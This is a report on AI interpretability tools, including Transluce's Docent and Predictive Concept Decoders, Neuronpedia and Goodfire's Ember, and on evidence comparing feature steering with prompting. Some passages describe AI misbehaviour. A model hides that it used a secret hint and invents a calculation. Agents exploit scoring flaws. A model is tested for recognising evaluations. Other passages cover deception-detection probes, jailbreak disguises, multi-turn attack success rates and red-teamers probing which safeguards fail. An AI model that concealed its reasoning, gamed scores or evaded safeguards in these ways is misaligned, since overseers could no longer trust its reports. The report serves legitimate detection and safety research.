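4. A language model reads them all together and sorts the mistakes into five to ten categories.

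A coding assistant can write this program from a request in plain English, and the user can check each step before it runs.

Transluce used the method to investigate why OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1 Codex did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Other uses include finding broken tests and catching agents that exploit a flaw in the scoring. According to Transluce's *Welcome to Docent*, the tool also helped align Claude 4.

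Docent needs only text, so it works on closed models whose activations outsiders can't see. It also has the weaknesses of LLM judges. Transluce warns that a model asked to compare two transcripts will probably report a difference even if there isn't a real one, so it recommends using such comparisons to propose hypotheses, not to confirm them. A judge that reads only the transcript also can't directly detect influences on the agent that don't appear in it.

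### Predictive Concept Decoders

In December 2025 Transluce returned to activations with Predictive Concept Decoders, which let a user ask questions about a model's internal state in plain English. An *encoder* turns the activations for each token into a short list of concepts, and a *decoder* uses the list to answer the question. The decoder has no access to the original activations, so a person can inspect the concepts it used.

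The encoder resembles a Top-K sparse autoencoder. It reads the residual stream halfway through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and keeps the 16 strongest of its 32,768 concepts for each token. It is trained to help the decoder predict text, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the activations.

The decoder is a second copy of Llama with a small set of extra trainable weights. Huang and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder on 48-token web passages, each split into three pieces of 16. Llama reads the first two pieces, the encoder compresses its activations on the second, and the decoder predicts the third. The decoder can't read the first two pieces, so it can do well only if the encoder passes on what they were about. The team then froze the encoder and trained the decoder further on questions about what Llama assumes about its user, such as the user's job or marital status.

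The concepts can be indirect. In one example, the system message given to Llama hinted that the user was male, but the encoder saw only the activations from the user's question, which was about hormonal imbalances. Relevant concepts on its list included the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

Huang and colleagues compared PCDs with asking Llama directly and with LatentQA, an earlier method whose decoder reads the activations without a concept list in between. Their tests covered cases in which a model's own account of itself is unreliable:

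- **Jailbreaks.** The team disguised 50 harmful requests in three ways and asked each method what the assistant was thinking about. When the disguise was a dream, the PCD identified the harmful action 50% of the time, and every other method scored below 30%.
- **Secret hints.** Llama received a "top-secret shortcut" containing the answer to a question about a large prime number. When asked whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to invent a clever calculation. The decoder often revealed the hint.
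- **Injected concepts.** The team added a direction for a concept, such as oceans, to Llama's activations. The PCD named the concept much more often than LatentQA or Llama did.

A single group measured all of this on one small model, and a language model graded the answers. The results also show that limiting the decoder to a readable list of 16 concepts per token leaves out information it could have used. Giving it the full activations instead more than tripled its score on the most complicated jailbreak, and that version was also the best at revealing hints.

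An ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the same data found more relevant concepts for the injected directions than the PCD's encoder did. Beyond about 100 million training tokens, the PCD's concepts stopped becoming much easier to interpret, and autoencoders allowed 50 active features per token produced more interpretable ones.

Huang and colleagues also used the decoder to look for reasons that Llama does not give. When Llama refuses a harmful request, it usually cites the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description mentioning legal contexts. They call this independent evidence because a separate process wrote the descriptions. But that description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept could be active on a wide range of texts, which makes the 48 of 50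 result weaker evidence than it seems.

The evidence is stronger for 9.11. The decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of its answers about decimal comparisons, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. This agrees with what Transluce had found earlier by suppressing neurons in Monitor.

### Which of Transluce's tools are open and maintained

Transluce published the code for Monitor and the description pipeline under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change it. Running it requires OpenAI and Anthropic API keys, along with a token for downloading restricted models such as Llama (Transluce, 2024). The 8-billion-parameter explainer and simulator models are also available to download. The repository last changed in March 2026, according to Transluce's GitHub page. The lab still works on neurons, and in April 2026 it updated a separate library that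 traces how they affect one another.

Huang and colleagues host an online demo where people can chat with a trained PCD, and they have published the method in full.

Docent, which analyses transcripts, is Transluce's most actively developed product. The code is public and Transluce updated it in July 2026, but GitHub shows no licence for it. Docent has also become harder to run independently. In April 2026 the documentation gave instructions for self-hosting, but a later version calls this "not a generally supported path" and directs most users to the hosted service. Companies with sensitive data can arrange their own deployment.

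### Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia, created by former Apple engineer Johnny Lin, is the main free option for searching and steering features. Its API launched in March 2024, nine months before Ember, and Neuronpedia says it was the first for interpretability. Lin made the platform open source a year later and announced the release in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025).

Unlike Goodfire, which trained its own dictionaries, Neuronpedia mostly hosts other people's. Its collection covers about 40 models, from GPT-2 Small (2019) to Google's Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Users can search more than 50 million features and other directions, either by comparing a phrase with the descriptions, as in Ember, or by running their own text through the model to find the features that fire most strongly. The second method helps when a description is wrong or missing.

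A steering request specifies a model, a layer's dictionary, a feature number and a strength. Neuronpedia's example uses the prompt "The most iconic structure on Earth is" and adds a feature from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, at a strength of 38.5 with a multiplier of 4. Adding a feature this way is the simplest kind of steering, and these numbers are not comparable with Ember's scale of −1 to 1.

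The API returns the steered reply and the model's normal reply together, so users can see what the edit changed.

With a free Neuronpedia account, users can also upload and steer with their own directions, not just features from a dictionary. But Neuronpedia doesn't support steering for everything it hosts. When it added features from a study of "misaligned personas" in 2025, its announcement listed steering for seven layers of Llama 3.1 8B but didn't mention it for Qwen 2.5 7B, an Alibaba model of similar size.

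The limit of 240 steering requests an hour makes Neuronpedia unsuitable for most commercial products. The documentation's example uses 48 tokens per reply, which would amount to about 11,500 tokens of steered text an hour. Ember allowed an organisation three million tokens an hour, counting input and output. A company could avoid Neuronpedia's limit by running the open-source code on its own GPUs.

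Neuronpedia released a faster engine for running and inspecting models in August 2026 and announced further tools on its blog in October. Decode, the organisation behind it, also maintains SAELens, a software library for training and analysing sparse autoencoders, and accepts donations for both projects.

### What the model developers provide

Golden Gate Claude let the public talk to a steered model but not choose the feature. Some of Anthropic's later research is easier for outsiders to try because it runs on open-weight models. In January 2026, Neuronpedia and Anthropic released a demo of the "Assistant Axis", a direction that tracks how far a model has drifted from its usual assistant character. The demo caps Llama 70B's activations along this direction and lets visitors compare the capped model's replies with normal ones in their own conversations. According to Neuronpedia, the capped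 version gives fewer harmful and flattering replies and is harder to jailbreak. Neuronpedia lists no Claude models.

Google and Alibaba release the weights of many of their models and have also published dictionaries for them. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope covers Gemma 2, and Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma 3. The second release includes both sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which learn to predict the output of a part of the network from its input. Alibaba released Qwen Scope for its Qwen models. These are downloadable files, so a user needs a GPU and some code to steer with them, or can use Neuronpedia, which hosts all three.

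Outside researchers supply some of Neuronpedia's dictionaries. Those listed for Gemma 4 come from David Chanin, those for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss from Andy Arditi, and Llama Scope from a team at Fudan University. Neuronpedia also hosts Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, so people could still look up some of Ember's features after Goodfire shut the API down.

### The providers compared

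"Reading" in this table means seeing what is active, and "editing" means changing it. Prices for Ember are per million tokens.

| Provider and tool | Legal form | Models | Unit exposed | Reading or editing | Price | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire: Ember | Company | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | SAE features | Both | $0.35 and $1.90 in August 2025 | Closed in February 2026 |
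| Transluce: Monitor | Nonprofit | Llama 3.1 8B | Neurons | Both | Free code, but it requires outside API accounts | Code last updated in March 2026 |
| Transluce: PCDs | Nonprofit | Llama 3.1 8B | Concepts learned by the encoder | Reading | Public demo | Research demo from December 2025 |
| Transluce: Docent | Nonprofit | Any model with saved transcripts | None, only text | Reading transcripts | Hosted service; company deployments by arrangement | Maintained |
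| Neuronpedia | Open-source project run by Decode | About 40 open-weight models | SAE features, probes, custom directions | Both, with steering on some models | Free, up to 240 steering requests an hour | Maintained |
| Anthropic: Golden Gate Claude | Company | Claude 3 Sonnet | One SAE feature | Editing, preset by Anthropic | Public demo | Ended in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind: Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 | Company | Gemma 2, Gemma 3 | SAE features, transcoders | Both, with the user's own software or Neuronpedia | Free | Available |
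| Alibaba: Qwen Scope | Company | Qwen | SAE features | Both, with the user's own software or Neuronpedia | Free | Available |

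## How well does steering a feature work, compared with prompting and other methods?

Prompting has outperformed steering in most published tests since 2024, although researchers disagree about how large the gap is and what causes it. Anyone who can steer a model can also prompt it, which takes one sentence and no access to the model's activations, so steering is worthwhile only if it does something prompting doesn't or does it better.

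### Goodfire's pirate test

Goodfire published its own small test when it launched Ember in December 2024. The company strengthened a pirate feature in Llama 3.3 70B by varying amounts and asked the model about the Andromeda galaxy each time. Claude scored each reply from 0 to 100 on whether it was coherent and sounded like a pirate.

| Strength | Goodfire's observations |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | A few touches of pirate speech |
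| 0.5 | The style shifts fully and Claude's score jumps |
| 0.6 | Most facts are right, but the galaxy's size is wrong |
| 1 | Many facts are wrong, with magnitudes shrunk to everyday ones and given in units such as knots |
| 1.4 | Every factual claim is wrong, but Claude's score is still high |

The model sounded like a pirate and got most of its facts right only at feature strengths in a narrow range above 0.5. Goodfire gave −1 to 1 as the typical range for Ember's edits, so a developer could stay within it and still get many wrong answers. Goodfire did not know why steering damages factual recall. The mention of knots suggests that the feature covers seafaring in general as well as pirate speech. If so, turning it up would push the model towards nautical answers even to a question about size.

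Claude gave the reply at 1.4 a high score because Goodfire had asked about coherence and pirate speech, and the reply had both, even though it was wrong about astronomy. A score from an LLM judge is evidence only about the qualities named in the judge's instructions. This is a bigger problem for steering than for prompting, because an edit to the residual stream affects everything the later layers compute and can cause damage that nobody thought to check for. Goodfire expected that a separate score for factual accuracy would fix this case, but warned that there might be other problems it hadn't found.

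The test covered one feature and one question, and Goodfire published no reply from a model simply told to talk like a pirate. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, a week-long project from January 2025, compared AutoSteer with prompting on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. It used 10 goals, such as "be professional" and "be creative", with 30 questions each. GPT-4o-mini scored the replies from 1 to 5 for coherence and for the requested behaviour.

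Prompting, which only added the goal to the end of the question, matched or beat AutoSteer on most goals and avoided AutoSteer's loss of about 0.6 points in coherence. When AutoSteer made one model more "creative", the model answered a request for a story about a magical forest with a string of words like "ideas", "magical" and "creative". Combining the prompt with AutoSteer changed behaviour the most, by a further 0.4 points, but coherence still fell.

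The project also tested having Llama 3.3 70B pick three of the ten features closest to the goal. On the 70B model this method beat AutoSteer on both scores, so part of AutoSteer's shortfall came from the features it chose. The author describes the numbers as directional, and Goodfire changed its software after the test.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made a much larger comparison the same month. It tested a dozen methods on Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, using 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 replies that included it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary ones. Methods that learn from examples used these 144 replies.

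The researchers then used each method to work the concept into replies to ten everyday instructions. For steering methods, they tried 14 strengths, used five of the instructions to choose the best strength for each concept, and reported the score on the other five. For prompting, a language model wrote a prompt from the concept's description, and the researchers placed it before each instruction.

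An LLM judge graded every reply 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contained the concept (*C*), responded to the instruction (*I*) and read fluently (*F*). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, and it is 0 if any grade is 0:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

Grades of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 1.2. A fluent reply that strongly expresses the concept but doesn't follow the instruction gets grades of 2, 0 and 2 and scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 1.33. This scoring suits steering because a strongly steered model often talks about the concept without answering the question.

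The table shows the mean scores, averaged over the two layers that the researchers tested in each model.

| Method | How it works | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | An instruction before the question | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | Retrains all the weights | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | Trains a small add-on to the weights | 0.64 | 0.59 |
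| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to detect and steer | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | Average activation with the concept minus the average without it | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature | Adds the dictionary feature whose label names the concept | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Four other ways of finding a direction, including the weights of a probe, averaged below 0.13.

The lowest score above zero is 1, for a reply graded 1 on all three criteria. SAE features averaged about 0.17, so at most one reply in six contained the concept, responded to the instruction and was readable. Prompting averaged 1.07 on the 9B model, so more than half of those replies met all three criteria. Prompting's score also rose by half from the smaller model to the larger one, while the score for SAE features stayed about the same. Two models from one family are too few to establish a trend, but both are small by current standards,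 and the gap could be wider for a model that follows instructions better.

The result for difference in means undermines a common argument for dictionaries, which is that they spare the user from collecting examples. Wu and colleagues put the cost of an example at under $0.00006, so 144 of them cost less than a cent. Steering with the average difference between them beat the SAE feature in about six comparisons out of ten. (The paper gives 58.7% in a table and 61.6% in the text.)

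Wu and colleagues also found that a feature can detect a concept very well and still be poor at making the model produce it. They used the examples to pick the dictionary feature whose activations best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. Features picked this way were much better at detecting concepts, but their average steering score was slightly lower, at 0.157 against 0.165.

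Wu and colleagues attributed the low scores at least partly to the labels. Neuronpedia's automated labels often describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas, so some of the 500 concepts described their features poorly. For the 2B model, they also had to use dictionaries trained on the model before its instruction training. However, their score doesn't measure factual accuracy, so it wouldn't reflect the kind of damage that Goodfire saw.

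### The 2026 reply

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested the explanation about labels in May 2026. They took their labels from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where people tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". Using 11 of its forums, they matched tags to features of Gemma 2 9B as follows:

1. They ran each post through the model and recorded the share of its tokens on which each feature fired.
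2. They treated each feature as a detector. With a threshold of 25%, for example, a feature that fires on 60 of a post's 200 tokens predicts the tag, and one that fires on 20 does not.
3. They compared the predictions with the real tags. A feature scored well for "baseball" if it picked out most of the baseball posts and few others. The researchers adjusted the score so that they could compare rare tags with common ones.
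4. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts, along with features that did poorly on an estimate of steering ability, and kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

They then clamped each feature at 20 strengths and graded the replies with AxBench's method. With tags from several of the forums, the features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. LoRA scored 0.59 on this model in AxBench and SAE features scored 0.17, so the new features did more than three times as well. AxBench's low score for SAE features is therefore an outdated measure of what well-chosen features can do.

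Prompting still scored higher, and its score also rose with the new labels, possibly because a simple tag makes a clearer prompt than an automated label. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That objection matters when judging what a dictionary has learned about a model, but a customer choosing between the two methods already benefits from that training.

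The reply also addresses a slightly different question from AxBench's. AxBench started from a sample of a dictionary's labels, good and bad, while Jørgensen and Hansen searched a dictionary of about 131,000 features for those that best matched each tag. Their results show that some features steer well, but not that a customer with a particular behaviour in mind will find one. Most of the tags are also topics, and a topic such as baseball is easier to match to a feature than a behaviour such as flattering the user less.

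Two checks make the result more credible. The researchers tuned their method on one layer and seven forums, so the other layer and four forums were new to it. They also steered 100 random features using their Neuronpedia labels and got scores close to AxBench's, so their test setup did not raise the scores. They write that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength for each concept, so this supposed difference probably doesn't explain the gap either.

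The same method did not work well when Jørgensen and Hansen tried to steer another model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the Llama Scope dictionary. Goodfire has a different dictionary for that model, so the failure may not apply to Ember, but it shows that good labels for one model and dictionary don't guarantee success with others.

They also found cases where the judge, GPT-4o, scored too low, in contrast to Claude's generous pirate scores. When they strengthened a feature for Spain, the model wrote code with a comment in Spanish, and GPT-4o gave it 0 for including the concept. A small trial with Danish students suggested that people would grade somewhat more generously than the judge, but found no clear evidence that the judge favours one method over another.

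### Why the label matters so much

Users of Ember or Neuronpedia usually find features through their labels, so a misleading label leads to the wrong edit. But experiments by Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that better labels are only part of the solution. The features they selected by matching against human tags steered better than random ones even with the original Neuronpedia labels. Some features steer better than others regardless of their labels, and the matching happened to find good ones.

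Even an accurate label describes only when a feature fires. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) shows how far the effect of steering can differ from that description. The usual check is to steer the feature once, at a typical strength, and see whether the output matches the label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered each feature at a range of strengths in both directions, and also steered several features together.

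One of their features in Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, activates on passages where the model says that it is an AI without feelings. They labeled it "AI self-disclaimer", asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?", and collected 96 replies at each steering strength. A negative strength turns the feature down.

| Strength | Replies with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% |
| −500 | 72.9% |
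| 0 (unsteered) | 87.5% |
| +500 | 34.4% |
| +1000 | 0% |

Turning the feature down removes the disclaimers, as its label suggests, but so does turning it up. At +500, the model instead writes about being "deep in contemplation and introspection." Steering can push the feature's activation to values the model never produces by itself, and the label doesn't describe its effect at those values.

Steering at +500 also damaged much of the text. Only 12 of the 96 replies were free of repeated phrases and reasonably varied in vocabulary, compared with 89 without steering. The automatic check common in steering studies, which looks for repeated words and very short replies, flagged none of the 96. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen warn that researchers who rely on such checks can report steered text as coherent when much of it is repetitive.

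A cleaner case comes from Gemma 2 2B, where turning down a feature with a similar label made the model speak as "we", an effect the label doesn't suggest. The model used this voice in all 36 steered replies, compared with 6% of unsteered ones, and the steered text was about as varied as normal text.

It is hard to say how often this happens. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 highest-ranked features in Qwen and found no other coherent switch of this kind, partly because many features had already damaged the text at the strengths where a change appeared. They also tested Goodfire's published dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B. Turning up a feature about AI capabilities put vocabulary on that subject into 50% to 80% of replies to unrelated requests, such as one for a tomato soup recipe, and most of the text remained fluent.

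### Side effects

Steering can change a model in unintended ways, but most tests measure little beyond the target behaviour. Goyal and Daumé, at the University of Maryland, divide the checks for side effects into three groups: whether the edit preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, whether it preserves behaviours closely related to the target, and whether those related behaviours hold up on unfamiliar inputs.

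*Evaluating feature steering*, an early study that Anthropic published in October 2024, tested 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political views, at steering factors from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, held up between −5 and 5, which Anthropic called the sweet spot, and fell sharply outside that range.

Within the sweet spot, steering a feature often affects more than its target. Turning up a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%, although the feature doesn't necessarily fire on texts about age. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, as expected. It also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for the feature about immigration.

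Turning up either of two features, "Neutrality and Impartiality" or "Multiple perspectives and balance", reduced bias scores in all nine categories that Anthropic tested, with little loss of accuracy. "Multiple perspectives" reduced bias by about 3% overall, but by much more in some categories, such as 17% for age bias. Anthropic also compared steering with prompting on abortion and immigration, and found that prompts had comparable effects, both intended and unintended. It described that comparison as limited, and the 29 features it tested are a tiny sample of the millions in the dictionary.

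O'Brien and colleagues found much larger side effects from a single useful edit. Steering a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini made the model much safer by one measure, so they also tested its effect on harmless requests and general ability. This table compares steering with a system prompt, a standing instruction to consider safety before answering. MMLU tests knowledge and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

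| Method | Refuses unsafe prompts | Refuses safe prompts | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 58% | 6% | 69% | 83% |
| System prompt | 70% | 18% | 68% | 84% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 91% | 41% | 59% | 70% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96% | 68% | 36% | 36% |

At the higher setting, the model refused two-thirds of the safe prompts. Its MMLU score fell close to 25%, the score expected from random guessing on four-option questions. The researchers found no refusals among its test answers, so the score fell because the model got more questions wrong. It chose option C far more often than any other.

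O'Brien and colleagues tested whether refusal itself caused the damage, perhaps because safety is tangled up with other abilities. They amplified a feature for Western philosophy instead, and the damage could be even greater. The model claimed that the computer scientist Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern in a milder form, with refusals of unsafe prompts rising from 60% to 80% while MMLU scores fell from 68% to 59%. The researchers concluded that feature steering in general causes the damage, although they used a small dictionary at one early layer of Phi-3 Mini, and a larger dictionary might allow more precise edits.

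Steering can also weaken a model's refusals.

Feature edits that are harmless individually can cause problems when combined. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen turned down three related features in Qwen, one for the philosophy of mind, one for AI disclaimers and one for wonder. Turning down any one of them left replies to requests for recipes and repair instructions intact. When they turned down all three at the same strength, the model sometimes laid out a recipe but filled parts of it with meaningless codes. This happened in 7 of 72 replies, compared with none of 360 when they turned down other sets of three features. AutoSteer returned edits to several features at once, so a developer who checked each edit separately could have missed such a problem.

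An average score can hide this sort of damage. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against social stereotypes worked as intended in models that had received only their initial training. In fine-tuned models, which most products use, the same steering mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, and the aggregate measures didn't show this.

### Where steering might still beat a prompt

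The evidence is mixed on whether steering gives developers the continuous scale of control that Eric Ho promoted. The pirate style appeared almost all at once, but Anthropic saw a more gradual effect when it turned up a feature for political neutrality: the share of anti-abortion answers rose from 32% to 50% across the sweet spot. Developers would need to measure how each feature responds to different steering strengths before relying on the scale. They can also prompt a model for "slightly" more of something.

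**Resistance to users.** A user can try to talk a model out of an instruction, because the instruction and the user's messages are text in the same conversation, but can't change an edit to the model's activations. Consistent with this, O'Brien and colleagues found that steering raised refusals far more than the system prompt did on single requests, many of them disguised to get past the model's safeguards. But against attacks spread over several turns, the system prompt did slightly better. Attackers succeeded 29% of the time with the prompt and 33% with the feature clamped to 12, compared with 56% with neither. The prompt also barely reduced the model's general ability.

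Developers could reduce the accuracy lost to steering by applying it only to suspicious requests, as Ember's conditional edits allowed. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless questions, and the model answers 36% of flagged questions correctly and 69% of the others. Overall accuracy would fall by less than one percentage point. That makes Goodfire's claim of a jailbreak defence with no effect on performance more plausible, as long as the detector rarely makes mistakes. But the defence would then depend largely on the detector, and a company with a good detector could simply block the flagged requests.

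In *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026) argue that small models follow instructions unreliably and that an instruction can get lost in a long prompt. They gave three small open models examples of how to find a path through a maze, then asked for a short path, a long path, or one that stayed away from the walls. With examples alone, the models succeeded on 12% to 29% of the short paths and on fewer than 4% of the others. The researchers report that their steering method matched or beat prompting.

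Their method differs from Ember's. It edits the *queries*, the activations that determine which earlier tokens the model draws information from, and it adjusts the edit for each reply, starting from a first attempt. In their tests, editing the residual stream, as Ember did, disturbed later layers 10 to 100 times as much. AxBench also found large differences between steering methods. On Gemma 2 2B, where prompting was weakest, a direction trained for steering came fairly close to prompting, scoring 0.57 against 0.71, but a ready-made dictionary feature scored only 0.16. Poor results from prompting are therefore a reason to consider trained steering methods, but a much weaker reason to buy access to a dictionary.

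Steering a feature uses no prompt tokens, but this saves little money when it replaces a short instruction. At Ember's price of $1.90 per million tokens in August 2025, a 50-token instruction would have added about $95 to the cost of a million requests, and 5,000 tokens of worked examples would have added $9,500. Steering could save money for a customer who needs that many examples, but fine-tuning also removes them from the prompt, and it scored far higher than dictionary features in AxBench.

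**Studying the model.** Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "an exercise in *controlled* damage", which makes it less useful in products. They see more value in research, where researchers can edit a feature to test whether it causes the behaviour its label describes. Some of these experiments are hard to run with a prompt. For example, Anthropic suppressed Claude Mythos Preview's recognition that it was being tested. Telling the model to ignore that possibility would have raised the subject of testing.

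Side effects still matter in that setting. If the model behaves worse after the edit, it may have been behaving well only because it recognised the test, or the edit may have damaged something else. Researchers can check by adding random directions of the same size and seeing whether behaviour changes in the same way. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did this with 50 random directions in Qwen. The random edits also made the text less varied, but they produced the meaningless codes in only 6 of 2,400 replies, so the researchers could attribute the codes to the three features they had turned down.

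## What have customers and partners used Goodfire's tools for?

Goodfire launched Ember mainly as a way to steer language models, but most of the customers and partners it has written about used its tools to read models' internal features. At the launch in December 2024, Goodfire named Rakuten, Apollo Research and Haize Labs as users. Goodfire says Haize Labs steered a language model, but only to look for weaknesses in it. Goodfire has since published work with the Arc Institute, Prima Mente, Mayo Clinic and Radical AI, all on scientific models.

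### Rakuten

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, runs AI agents whose users write in English and Japanese. It wanted to remove any personal data from their messages before sending the text to outside model providers. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, which Goodfire wrote with Rakuten staff and published in October 2025, describes the detector they built.

The detector had to be cheap to run because it would check every message. It also needed high recall, meaning it had to catch nearly all the personal data, even if it raised some false alarms. Rakuten did not want to train on its users' real data, so the training examples had to be synthetic, written by a language model.

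Goodfire's solution was a "sidecar", a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that runs alongside the model that answers the user. Each message goes through the sidecar, but the system uses only its internal activations. It takes the residual stream after layer 12, passes it through a sparse autoencoder's encoder, and gives the feature activations to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The random forest labels each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these. The system never uses the autoencoder's decoder, so it does no steering.

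For Rakuten, Goodfire trained a new dictionary of 32,768 features on English and Japanese web text, instead of using the chat-trained one that Ember's other customers had.

Goodfire compared the random forest with three alternatives, all trained on the same kind of synthetic data:

- **Activation probes**, which read the raw activations without an autoencoder.
- **Attention probes**, which learn how much weight to give each token.
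- **DeBERTa**, a much smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task.

The feature-based probe had higher recall on Rakuten's real messages than the activation and attention probes, and its performance dropped less between synthetic and real data. It equalled DeBERTa on Goodfire's "exact match" measure, which requires a detector to mark an item's boundaries precisely. It did worse than DeBERTa on "partial match", which requires marking at least half of the item's tokens, so it left more items mostly or entirely unmarked. Partial match is arguably the more important measure for a filter meant to prevent leaks.

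Goodfire also reports that its detector was about 10 times cheaper than using GPT-5 Mini as a judge and 500 times cheaper than using Claude Opus 4.1, with comparable accuracy. (Its customer story, *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, gives the range as 15 to 500 times.) The savings come from running a small model, so they apply equally to probes without an autoencoder. DeBERTa is smaller than Llama 3.1 8B and would presumably be cheaper still for a single task.

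When Goodfire prompted Llama 3.1 8B to find the personal data and write down its answer, the model got an F1 score of 51%. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct.) The probe on the same model's features got 96%. Goodfire concludes that a model's activations can contain information that a prompt fails to bring out. But an appendix suggests that most of the experiments used the base version of Llama, which has had no instruction training. If the prompted model was also the base version, its trouble with following instructions could explain part of the gap.

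Goodfire was surprised that the autoencoder helped. Earlier studies had mostly found that probes on features do no better than probes on raw activations and transfer less well to unfamiliar data. Goodfire suggests several possible reasons for the different result but has confirmed none of them. The shift from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in earlier studies. Goodfire's dictionary was smaller than usual for the size of the model, which may have kept concepts from splitting into many narrow features. Its probes labelled single tokens, whereas the earlier studies classified whole prompts. Much of the data was Japanese, which Llama 3.1 does not officially support. The autoencoder did not help on English data alone when tested on the training distribution. It generally did help when Goodfire deliberately mislabelled between 1% and 50% of the training examples.

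Goodfire says the probe is not always the right choice when a fine-tuned DeBERTa does as well or better. The probe's advantage comes when a company adds a second or third detection task. To detect something new with a fine-tuned model, the company has to retrain it without harming what it already does, or run another model beside it. With a sidecar already running, the company can train another small classifier on the same activations at almost no extra running cost, without affecting the existing detectors.

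Rakuten put the detector into production, which Goodfire calls the first known use of sparse autoencoders for guardrails in a large company. Rakuten employees co-wrote the research post, but Goodfire's customer story quotes nobody from Rakuten. The 44 million monthly users in the story's title are people in Japan who use any of Rakuten's services, and Goodfire does not say how many use the AI agents. The production messages are private, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

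### Apollo Research and Haize Labs

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, used Ember, but Goodfire's launch announcement gives no results from that work. In February 2025, Apollo published *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues), a study of Llama 3.3 70B, the larger of Ember's two models. The study tested whether probes trained on simple examples could detect deceptive replies in more realistic situations.

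Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes*, a LessWrong summary of their work, that probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder worked less well than probes on the model's activations. Whether or not the autoencoder was Goodfire's, this is one of the earlier results that made the Rakuten finding surprising. The researchers also warn that their probe may partly detect text about deception instead of deception itself, because it fired much less on replies unrelated to deception. They call such probes promising for monitoring but not yet good enough as a robust defence. The paper passed peer review at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

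*Among Us* (2025), a study from outside Goodfire, tested the use of features for detection and steering in language models playing the party game, in which impostors lie to the other players. Features correlated with deception worked well for detecting it, but steering with them did not work.

Goodfire's *Our approach to safety* reports that Goodfire and Haize Labs, a company that looks for flaws in AI models, used feature steering to probe model behavior and identify possible vulnerabilities. For example, a tester might strengthen a feature and see which safeguards fail. This use makes sense because steering's side effects matter less when no customer sees the output. But the tester still has to check whether an ordinary user could trigger the same weakness with a prompt. Goodfire describes the collaboration in one sentence and gives no figures.

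### Evo 2

Goodfire worked with the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, to interpret Evo 2, a model of DNA. Arc and its collaborators trained Evo 2 on 9 trillion base pairs from all domains of life, and it predicts the next letter of a sequence as a language model predicts the next word. Reading the model's internal features is especially useful because people can't judge its output by looking at it.

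Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 26 of the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, using equal amounts of data from organisms with and without cell nuclei. It reported in *Interpreting Evo 2* (February 2025) that it had tried several layers and found the most interesting features in this one. The autoencoder turns the layer's 4,096 numbers at each position into 32,768 feature activations. Goodfire interpreted the features by comparing where each one fired with existing genome annotations, rather than asking a language model to describe them. Some features matched stretches of DNA that code for proteins, while others matched particular protein shapes or prophages, the remains of viruses in bacterial genomes.

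Goodfire also tried to steer Evo 2 to design proteins, but it reported only "early signs of life" and found steering considerably more complex than in a language model. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* describes the same autoencoder more confidently, as a tool that can control features to generate specific DNA sequences. Goodfire's more cautious account is probably more reliable because Goodfire did the work.

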